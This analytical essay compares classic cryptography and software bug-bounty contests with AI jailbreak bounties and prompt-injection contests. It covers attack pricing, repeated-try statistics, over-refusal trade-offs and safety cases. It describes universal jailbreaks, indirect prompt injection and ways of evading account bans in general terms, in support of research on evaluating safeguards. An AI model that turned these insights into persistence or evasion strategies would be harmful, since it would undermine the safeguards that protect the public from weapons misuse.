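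Graders also make mistakes in both directions. Sharma and colleagues found that answers could score points just by being very long, and that their grader did not reliably distinguish general knowledge from usable instructions. It may therefore have passed some useless answers and failed some dangerous ones.

The most mechanical test isn't always the best one for a sponsor to choose. Telegram's first contest had an almost perfectly mechanical test, but it excluded the attack that mattered most to users. A grader who reads answers about weapons is at least examining what people are worried about. Although the sponsor of an AI bounty can't remove the need for judgement, it can have somebody else do the grading.

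### Promising to pay and promising to change the product

Most sponsors committed only to paying. OpenAI, for example, does not say what would happen to a model if somebody won. In the factoring challenge this hardly mattered, because users could choose longer keys whatever the sponsor did. Users of a closed AI model have no such option, so they depend on the developer to act.

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI)'s 90-day deadline is the strongest commitment in the table. It works because ZDI does not make the product, so a company that ignores a flaw from Pwn2Own knows that ZDI will publish it. Anthropic's 30-day rule for weaknesses in its safeguards is weaker because Anthropic's own officer decides whether a weakness is material.

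People who search for software flaws may need more than the software maker's promise to pay. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) lists five ways the maker could cheat them, such as refusing to pay or having an accomplice report a flaw that the maker had planted. The paper proposes a trusted third party that checks each report, ranks its severity and holds the prize money in escrow.

Nonpayment does not seem to be the main problem in AI. Anthropic paid its demonstration winners $25,000 more than it had promised. Ozment's remedy also includes an outsider who checks and ranks the reports, and this part would be more useful because the sponsor usually does that work itself. An escrow agent controls only the money, so a commitment to suspend a model would need other enforcement, such as a contract or a regulator.

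### Why a prize is not the cost of an attack

Sponsors set prizes to suit their budget and purpose, usually before anyone knows how hard the target is to break, so a prize can be far too low or too high as an estimate of the cost of breaking it. The RSA-896 prize was about a twelfth of what renting the computing would have cost, and EFF spent about 20 times what it won. Anthropic's $20,000 prize for a universal jailbreak, however, was more than three times what an average winner's hours were worth at Schneier's rate of $125 an hour.

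The cost of an attack also depends on the equipment and skills the attacker already has. EFF had to pay for a whole machine to find its first DES key, but later keys cost little more than the electricity. In Anthropic's demonstration, participants spent about 3,700 hours and four entrants succeeded, or about 925 hours per success. At $125 an hour, someone who hired participants at random until one succeeded would have paid about $116,000. That is nearly 20 times the roughly $6,000 the jailbreak would have cost someone with a winner's skills. A criminal's cost is probably somewhere between the two, and closer to the lower figure if they know whom to ask.

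The price a buyer will pay for an attack is separate from the cost of developing it. In The Register's *So you’ve got a zero-day* (2018), Brian Gorenc, who ran ZDI, said that $100,000 for a good exploit is "small change" to a government that fires missiles worth hundreds of thousands. ZDI pays less than such governments, but sellers know that the sale is legal and that the software's maker will learn of the flaw.

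### The market price of a break

A market might be more reliable than prizes. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposes using rising rewards to reveal a product's "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it.

Schechter's method sets an upper and a lower limit on a product's cost to break. To find the upper limit, somebody offers a reward for a flaw and buys one. If a tester will sell an exploit for $5,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break is no higher. To find the lower limit, the maker offers a reward for every new flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop. If nobody will report a flaw for $20,000, the maker can claim that finding one costs at least that much.

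Schechter cited the RSA prizes as an early example and thought they had put a reassuring lower limit on the cost of breaking RSA. The limit was correct but very loose, because the computing needed to factor RSA-2048 with known methods would cost about 150 billion times the unclaimed $200,000 prize. Cryptographers could estimate the cost much better from the factoring records and a formula. A market price is more useful for software, where no such formula exists.

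When people work for reasons other than money, the prize they accept can be far below what a hostile buyer would have to pay for the same break, so it does not set an upper limit on that price. RSA Data Security got EFF's result for $10,000, but no criminal could have hired EFF to build its machine for that sum, because EFF was spending its own money to make a political argument.

The lower limit depends on people preferring the reward to their other options. VUPEN said it would not have given Google its Chrome exploit for even $1 million. The limit also depends on the maker paying every finder. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and the original rules for the GPT-5.5 bounty offered the full prize only for the first universal jailbreak. A tester who suspects that somebody has already won has less reason to report a second one. Anthropic's May 2025 bounty, which offered a reward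 for each verified universal jailbreak, was closer to Schechter's design.

Ozment pointed out that Schechter's market is an auction with one buyer and many sellers. Because the reward rises over time, a tester who has found a flaw wants to wait, and reports it only for fear that somebody else will report it first. That fear is reasonable if some flaws are easier to find than others, because several people will then find the easy ones. The collisions at Pwn2Own, in which more than one party had found the same bug, offer some support for this. The AI companies have not published figures for duplicate reports of jailbreaks, so it is hard to tell how much a tester risks by withholding one.

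Ozment also objected to the expense. A maker that advertises a $20,000 security level has to keep paying $20,000 for every flaw, and reports often surge after a release, when customers start using the product in ways the testers had not tried. Ozment also discussed Eric Rescorla's argument that looking for flaws may not reduce break-ins if a product contains so many that removing a few makes no difference. Ozment thought the price would still be useful for comparing products even in that case.

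Anthropic and OpenAI have both raised their rewards over time, as Schechter recommended. Anthropic raised its maximum from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 and later $35,000, and OpenAI doubled its maximum to $50,000. But the companies were also changing the models, safeguards and questions, so the increases do not show how the price of breaking any one system changed.

In Schechter's example, a system that costs $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money, provided the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Neither assumption carries over well to weapons. Someone who wants to make a pathogen isn't trying to earn back the cost of the jailbreak, so the cost stops them only if they can't afford it. And once a jailbreak circulates, any number of users can share the cost.

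### What the participants earned per hour

Prize money divided by working time roughly indicates whether a challenge paid enough to attract skilled people. The publicity for Anthropic's first bounty mentioned a reward of up to $15,000 and more than 3,000 hours of attacks, which works out at $5 an hour. That figure is unfair to Anthropic because $15,000 was the maximum for a single report, so the table also gives Anthropic's total payout divided by Sharma and colleagues' best estimate of the hours.

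| Programme | Calculation | Pay per hour | Share of Schneier's $125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bounty, top reward for one report | $15,000 ÷ 3,000 | $5 | 4% |
| First bounty, everything Anthropic paid | $95,000 ÷ 4,720 | $20 | 16% |
| Demonstration, prizes announced | $30,000 ÷ 3,700 | $8 | 6% |
| Demonstration, prizes paid | $55,000 ÷ 3,700 | $15 | 12% |
| Demonstration, winners' hours only | $55,000 ÷ 200 | $275 | 220% |

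The $20 figure could be as low as $13 or as high as $29 because the hours are uncertain. The total behind it also includes nearly $3,000 that Anthropic paid participants to fill in surveys about their time. For the demonstration, the $8 figure better reflects the money that attracted people, since Anthropic decided on the extra prizes after the contest. People who started in the first two days were working for no reward.

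All the averages are far below Schneier's "conservative" 1998 rate of $125 an hour, and even further below its 2025 equivalent of about $240. The four winning entries earned about $275 an hour, but a professional deciding whether to enter could not count on winning.

At $125 an hour, 4,720 hours of expert work would have cost $590,000, about six times what Anthropic paid. The difference of about half a million dollars is probably partly skilled labour that participants donated, and partly work that was worth less than $125 an hour because beginners did it or people repeated each other's failures. Anthropic had chosen participants partly for their experience, and they ranged from university professors and professional jailbreakers to motivated newcomers.

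Low pay does not show that the attackers were weak. Schneier listed prestige and boredom alongside money as reasons for doing cryptanalysis. Neither EFF nor Biham, who won Matsui's FEAL challenge, can have entered for the money. But Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which bug hunters ranked rewards among their most important motives, which fits what happened when Google raised its rewards. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes a market that price does not entirely define, and recommends that defenders also pay for tools that make flaws easier to find.

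Motives other than money are strongest when people can talk about their work. A winner of Anthropic's demonstration got their name on the company's website. Testers in OpenAI's first three biology rounds had to keep even their findings secret, so OpenAI probably needs to pay more than Anthropic for the same quality of attack. Outsiders cannot calculate whether it does, because OpenAI has not published how many hours its testers worked.

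### Who believed the results, and why

The RSA numbers were public, so the people who set key lengths did not have to trust the sponsor or the solvers. They could check the factors themselves and compare the reported effort with earlier records.

In the DES contest, EFF needed to convince politicians, banks and the press, and it had an interest in embarrassing the government. That interest did not weaken the result, because anyone could check the key and study the published design of the machine. Felten's team also became convincing about SDMI's watermarks once it published its methods.

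A defender's claim of success is harder to believe, though less so if the tester would have been happy to report a failure. ZDI's business depends on flaws in other companies' products, so a failed attack at Pwn2Own is more credible evidence of security than a failed attack in the maker's own laboratory. The closest equivalent for AI safeguards is the UK's AI Security Institute, but even its findings on Fable 5 reached the public through Anthropic's system card.

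Vendor bounties persuade people more slowly, through a record of repairs. Wang and colleagues cite Google's figure that it paid 632 researchers in 68 countries in 2023. Such a record shows that a company responds to reports and fixes flaws, which is a reason to trust its conduct even when nobody knows how many flaws remain.

The 1,000 hours of testing that Anthropic announced for Fable 5 did not reassure US officials once Amazon had shown them a jailbreak. This is partly because a counterexample is stronger evidence than a long list of failed attempts. Amazon's warning was also more credible because it was a partner of Anthropic with no apparent wish to embarrass it. Officials acted on a paper that almost nobody else had read, so outsiders had to choose between Anthropic's account and the government's.

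A company can also lose trust by being open about flaws. Ozment imagined a firm that buys reports of flaws in its product and fixes them, while a competitor with no such programme boasts that nobody has found any flaws in its own. Anthropic has disclosed several universal jailbreaks of its classifiers, while OpenAI has published no results from its biology bounties. The difference lies in what the companies chose to publish, but a hasty reader might conclude that OpenAI's safeguards are stronger.

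### Whether the challenges did the work

These challenges may have had little effect on trust and only advertised a reputation that came from elsewhere. Schneier held a view close to this, crediting people's trust in DES and RSA to years of expert analysis. He thought experts had done the analysis because the systems were interesting or widely used, and added that the best products available had never been the subject of a contest. Schechter claimed only that RSA's prizes had "possibly" helped the industry adopt it.

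The unclaimed prizes fit this reading well. Cryptographers kept criticising Telegram after both its contests, and it gained hundreds of millions of users anyway. Cryptographers also concluded that FEAL-8 was a bad cipher despite its prize. No sceptical expert in the cases here changed their mind because a prize had gone unclaimed.

The successful breaks are harder to explain away. Wiener's detailed design for a DES-cracking machine had been public for four years when officials told Congress in 1997 how hard the cipher was to break. A working machine reached policymakers when expert analysis had not. Even if RSA's contest only drew attention to the work, as Schneier thought, the earlier analysis had lacked that attention.

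Even if people trusted RSA mostly because of its reputation, AI safeguards cannot yet rely on reputation in the same way. Outsiders cannot study the filters at leisure, and Anthropic went through at least four versions of its classifiers in under two years, so no version has had time to build up a long record of analysis. Trust in AI safeguards therefore has to depend more on bounty results than trust in RSA ever depended on its prizes.

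A company can still build a record over several versions by publishing how each bounty's results compared with what outsiders later found. Anthropic has published one such comparison, for the third generation of its classifiers, where outside experts found universal jailbreaks that the bounty had missed. One case is too few to estimate how often a clean bounty result is wrong, but ten or twenty would give customers a reasonable idea of how far to trust the next clean result.

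## Where the comparison fails for safeguards that work by probability

Once somebody has factored a number, the result is permanent, whereas a jailbreak may work on one try and fail on the next because a model's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. A safeguard therefore blocks a share of harmful requests, and that share depends on who is asking, how often they try and which version they are attacking.

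### Repeated tries

Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of harmful requests, so each try has a 1% chance of getting through. The chance that 100 independent tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries, and over 99% in 500.

A high published block rate can overstate how well a safeguard holds up against an attacker who keeps trying. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions to produce 10,000 test examples, and the new classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, an attacker would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 1,000.

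Real tries are not independent, however. A filter that blocks a request once will probably block it again. Imagine that 90% of harmful requests never get through and the other 10% get through one time in ten. The average is still 1% per try, but after 100 tries at each request an attacker will have answers to only about 10% of them, not 63%. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the spread of these chances across requests can reverse the ranking of attack methods. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

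Human attackers also learn from their failures, so their later tries are more likely to succeed than the simple formula predicts. But learning takes time. In Anthropic's public demonstration, entrants who had already answered seven of the eight questions still needed at least three hours of active work on the last one.

Account bans limit the number of tries. If each try has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the account banned, the attacker succeeds before the ban about 17% of the time. With two replacement accounts, the chance rises to 42%. The protection depends heavily on how hard it is to open a new account, and a bounty that lets participants keep trying does not measure that. Monitoring after the fact can't take back an answer, but it can stop an attacker who needs weeks of help.

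An attacker may also need a technique to work every time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes prompts that succeed at least once in several tries from prompts that succeed on all of them. A prompt that works 90% of the time is almost certain to work at least once in five tries, but has only a 59% chance of working all five times. The chance of at least one success matters more if failures are obvious, as refusals are, because the attacker can try again, but the chance of succeeding every time matters more if some failures are wrong answers that a novice would believe.

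Chance plays a part in the older challenges too. EFF was lucky to find its DES key in 56 hours, and unreliable exploits fail on stage at Pwn2Own. But nobody knows the odds that a new jailbreak will work, while cryptographers could calculate the exact odds of finding a DES key because every key was equally likely and nobody had to try one twice.

### What no successes can show

When nobody wins a bounty, statistics can still set an upper limit on how likely success was. The usual shortcut is the rule of three:

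1. Suppose each of n participants has the same chance p of success, independently of the others. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n.
2. Find the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time, by setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
3. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If nobody succeeds in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the chance of success is about 3/n. In Anthropic's first bounty, none of the 183 active participants won, which gives a limit of 3/183, or about 1.6% per participant.

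This is a weak limit. If each participant's true chance of success were 1.6%, there would be an 81% chance that at least one of another 100 similar participants would succeed. To lower the limit to 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 participants with no successes.

The calculation also treats participants as interchangeable, although some worked far longer than others. It depends, too, on Anthropic's decision not to count the report that exploited a software error. Counting that report as one success among the 183 participants would raise the limit to about 2.6%.

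The later public demonstration provides a rough check. Of the 339 people who got past the first question, four (1.2%) answered all eight, and Anthropic judged one person's method (0.3%) clearly universal. Both figures are below 1.6%, but the classifiers, questions and participants differed, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

Analysts may be tempted to count attempts instead of people because there are many more attempts. In its January 2026 summary, Anthropic divided one high-risk vulnerability by 198,000 attempts on its newest classifiers to get a rate of 0.005 per thousand queries. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, so applying the rule of three to the attempts would give an upper limit of one universal jailbreak per 66,000 attempts.

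That limit would be badly misleading. One person makes thousands of attempts, each informed by the last, and no single request could have won, because a universal jailbreak has to work on several questions. The limit also allows much more risk than its size suggests. The 198,000 attempts took about 1,736 hours, or 114 an hour. Someone who worked for 30 hours at that pace would make about 3,400 attempts, and would have about a 5% chance of success if the limit were the true rate per attempt. Anthropic's summary gives hours and attempts but not the number of participants, so readers can't calculate a limit per person.

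Telegram and most software companies published too little for even this kind of estimate, so AI developers that report the number of participants and the hours spent have improved on the older contests. These developers still have to treat each person as the unit in their estimates and account for the possibility that the strongest attackers did not take part.

### Harm comes in degrees

Anyone can check a claimed factorization of RSA-260 by multiplying the two primes. A model's answer can be partly right, or correct but too vague to use, so someone has to decide at what point it becomes harmful. That judgment also changes over time. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, for instance, the same model behaviour scores lower once other tools can do the same.

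A sponsor can replace a pass mark with a score. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes grading each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unguarded model gives). It also considers penalising attackers for submitting wrong answers, because a real novice who acted on one would lose time. Anthropic's bounty did not penalise wrong answers, which made the task easier than a criminal's.

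Software has the same problem to a lesser degree, since engineers argue about how much an attacker could do with a flaw. Apple uses target flags to settle some of those arguments mechanically. An AI company could similarly train its safeguards to protect a harmless invented secret that anyone could recognise if an entrant extracted it. No grader would be needed, but the result would apply to weapons questions only if the safeguards protected the secret and weapons information equally well.

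### Refusing more requests

A developer can make almost any filter harder to beat by making it refuse more requests. A model that refuses everything is perfectly robust but useless. A longer RSA key takes more computing, but it doesn't reject legitimate users.

Anthropic made its safety margin, the probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution, much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch so that it could release the model for other uses while it refined the classifier. On 7 August it replaced the classifier with one that cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model.

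A bounty on the original biology classifier would mostly have tested a near-total ban. The new classifier is far more useful, but Anthropic said only that it had verified it would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests and dual-use research. Without a jailbreak result for the new version, outsiders cannot tell how much protection, if any, the company gave up for the 85%.

Every robustness figure therefore needs a false positive figure from the same version at the same setting, along with a statement of which population the false positives were measured on. A filter that refuses 0.05% of all traffic can refuse a large share of biologists' questions, because few of Anthropic's customers are biologists. Cunningham and colleagues write that the extra refusals and computing of the first improved classifiers also made them less practical to deploy.

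The pressure continues after release. In June, when Fortune (2026) asked about Fable 5's safeguards on AI development work, Anthropic said that users might see more false positives as it adapted the classifiers to new threats.

Pwn2Own addresses this problem by testing each product in its default configuration, so a browser maker can't win by disabling features for the contest. AI bounties could also test the settings that customers get.

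### Results that go out of date

RSA-2048 has not changed since 2001, so every year without a factorization adds to the evidence that it is hard to factor. Developers keep replacing AI models and classifiers, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next.

Anthropic acknowledged in May 2025 that the classifiers it had deployed might be less robust than those in the public demonstration, because they were smaller and meant to produce fewer false positives. It had some evidence that they were better. On a set of successful attacks from its bounty testing, the new classifiers blocked 98.3% and the older ones 93.1%. But people had designed those attacks for an early version, and someone attacking the new classifiers would have looked for weaknesses specific to them.

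A result can also apply to only one way of using a model. Longpre and colleagues report that developers need to know the model, version, access channel and sometimes the user's location before they can fix a flaw, but most reporting systems ask only for the model or leave the rest to an open-ended field. Readers of a safeguard claim need the same details, because a jailbreak that fails on a company's website may work through another company's product that uses the same model.

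Browsers change every few weeks, so Pwn2Own results also go out of date. But users can look up their browser's version number to see whether a result applies to them. If AI companies gave their safeguards public version numbers, customers could at least see when the evidence behind a claim was out of date.

### Patches and their relatives

Correcting a faulty line of code usually removes the flaw. A classifier has no such line, so engineers retrain it on examples of the jailbreak. The retrained classifier may block the reported wording but miss a close variant. Anthropic notes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

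In one experiment, retraining on examples based on earlier bounty attacks stopped most of the later ones, which is encouraging. Anthropic also expects that defending against one category of jailbreak can help against entirely new ones. But the earlier and later attacks came from the same bounty, so the later ones probably resembled the earlier ones more than a future attacker's would.

Clymer and colleagues suggest a better test. When someone finds a jailbreak, the developer makes several variations and gives each to a different attacker, who works against the patched system. This shows whether the patch stops the whole family of attacks or only the one reported.

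Variants of the same attack can also work on models from different companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found that one attack template worked on 45% to 58% of the forbidden behaviours tested on three Google models, and on 33% for a model from Meta and another from Cohere. If one company patches its model, the others remain exposed until somebody tells them, and Longpre and colleagues found that the person who discovered the flaw usually has to do this.

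Software flaws also come in related groups, which is why Microsoft has paid for new bypass techniques. The difference from AI safeguards is one of degree, but it affects how much credit a company should give itself for each repair.

### No formula for the next jailbreak

Cryptographers can start from the computing that the latest factoring record took and estimate the cost of breaking a 2,048-bit key, because they have a formula for how the work grows. For jailbreaks, the nearest equivalent is the formula that Feng and colleagues use to predict the success of repeated tries:

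1 − S(N) = (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

S(n) is the share of harmful requests that an attack gets answered at least once in n tries, and N is a larger number of tries. The exponent α comes from fitting a curve to the attack's chances of success on different requests. A small α means the attack has almost no chance on many requests, so extra tries raise the share answered only slowly. If an attack gets 40% of requests answered within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the share still unanswered after 1,000 tries is 0.6 × 0.1^0.4, or about 24%, so the attack will have succeeded on about 76%.

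In tests, Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. This would be useful to a developer who can't run every attack thousands of times. But Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted values describe one set of requests, attacked in one way and graded by one judge. If any of these changes, the prediction may change too.

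The formula gives the cost of repeating a known attack but not the cost of inventing a new one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) has a similar limit. It predicts the increase in rare failures as people send more queries, but does not study what happens when they change the kind of query, as a determined attacker will.

AI safeguards also have no equivalent of key length. The owner of an RSA key can add bits and calculate roughly how much more work an attacker faces, but nobody can say how many more hours a jailbreaker would need to get past a classifier twice the size.

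But cryptography's advantage is smaller than this suggests. The estimates for SIKE were accurate for the known attack but did not apply to the one that broke it. RSA's formula has held up better because people have spent decades searching for other methods of attack.

### Contests that publish success rates

A contest that reports only whether anybody won is not very informative if somebody will always get through. Gray Swan, which later ran the contests on Fable 5's safeguards, has published success rates instead. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, it invited the public to attack 22 models acting as agents in 44 simulated workplaces. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and got the agents to break their rules more than 62,000 times.

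The prize fund was $171,800, or less than $3 per success. Entrants won prizes for the number of breaks, speed and being first. Automated judges made the initial decisions, and entrants could appeal to human experts from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute and its US counterpart coordinated the judging, which made it more independent than in the companies' own bounties. However, the institute and several developers also sponsored the contest.

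Every model failed on every behaviour at some point, so a pass-or-fail result would have made them all look the same, but their failure rates differed. In a direct attack, the user tries to talk the agent into breaking its rules. In an indirect attack, or indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page.

| Kind of violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | All |
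|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking private information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Adopting a forbidden goal | 7.0% | none tested | 7.0% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All kinds together | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

The percentages, from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, are success rates per user session, and one session can contain many attempts. The rate per attempt is only 3.4% (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts). Neither rate measures a criminal's chance of success, because entrants chose what to attack, and prizes for the number of breaks gave them a reason to repeat easy ones. The rates are more useful for comparing models under the same rules, though OpenAI's o3 may look weaker than it is because it was added late.

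Gray Swan then selected 4,700 strong attacks from the contest and ran them on 19 models, some of which had not taken part. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours with one query per behaviour, and most did so on close to 100% with ten. These rates are high partly because the attacks had already worked on at least one model, so they indicate how well an agent would resist attacks already in circulation, rather than how hard it is to invent a new one.

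Most of the contest tested whether an agent follows its operator's rules, and indirect attacks usually target the user rather than help the user cause harm. Only the prohibited-content results are similar to tests of the weapons safeguards in the biology bounties, and those results also covered scams and copyrighted text.

Gray Swan has repeated the exercise, which helps with the problem that results expire. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its platform with a larger contest, IPI Black, which had $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios each week until 2 November. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. According to the Beam report, entrants attacked the software in which companies run their agents, which is more realistic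 than the simulated workplaces of 2025.

A falling success rate over such a series would not prove that models had improved, because the attackers might have become weaker. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, believes fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The top entrant on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan could test for weaker attackers by keeping one old model in every round and checking whether the success rate against it also fell.

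### From attack effort to estimated risk

A success rate still doesn't show whether a model is safe enough to release. Clymer and colleagues describe how a hypothetical developer could connect the two with a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Their example concerns novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and it works like this:

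1. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represent a particular route to large-scale harm.
2. Paid attackers try to get them answered. The developer records how many requests each person gets answered and how long it takes.
3. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time.
4. Experts estimate how many novices would try each year, how long they would persist, how likely they would be to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success would do.
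5. A model combines these figures into an expected amount of harm per year, and subtracts the harm that would have happened without the AI.
6. The developer releases the system only if the result is below the threshold. It keeps testing afterwards, and if the forecast approaches the threshold, it improves the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice needs answers to 60 requests and can make three a day. Without safeguards, that takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 40 days, the novice needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success. If 30% of would-be attackers would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 60, the safeguards cut the number who reach that chance of success to one-sixth. The time a jailbreak takes is therefore meaningful in this model, because it can be compared with the time attackers are willing to spend.

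The model rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say that some are false, but they think a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. One assumption is that each attempt is independent of the others, but attackers can share jailbreaks, so one person's success may help many others. Another is that AI affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.

The one-month deadline depends on a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, which leaves time to react. But the simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not prompt more people to attempt misuse, though a famous one might. Clymer and colleagues concede that a month would be too slow if someone could do great harm within days or with only a few requests, as may be true of some cyberattacks.

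The argument also depends on the safeguards staying on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The danger may have been slight, because contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, but a bounty on the public system could not have revealed the lapse.

The largest uncertainty is in the experts' estimates. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. In the month they published it, Anthropic wrote that nobody could yet make confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophic harm from this kind of misuse. A developer could probably get a result on either side of the threshold by choosing different experts.

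Even so, their approach would make disagreements more specific. Critics could dispute the number of attackers or the hours per jailbreak and see how much each changed the answer. The approach also sets a threshold and a consequence in advance, which the biology bounties don't. But the company still runs the tests, chooses the experts and decides whether it has crossed its own threshold, so outsiders would need access to the inputs.

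### Software is uncertain too

A software engineer could fairly object that software has most of these problems too. Nobody can prove that a browser is secure, its code keeps changing, engineers disagree about how severe flaws are, and a repair may miss a related flaw. Bug bounties help despite these problems, as curl's did.

Longpre and colleagues build on this experience by adapting the reporting practices of software security to AI. They argue that outsiders bring broader knowledge, more independence and greater speed than a company's own staff. This argument is consistent with the statistics. If a bounty uncovers a jailbreak and the company can block it and its close variants, users are safer, even if nobody can calculate by how much.

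The objection is weaker for a bounty that nobody wins. A browser maker doesn't have to show that its product will resist attack before releasing it, and can send users a patch if somebody breaks it. AI developers with policies like OpenAI's have to judge their safeguards sufficient before they release a dangerous model. If they are wrong, a patch will stop the next attacker but won't take back instructions somebody has already copied.
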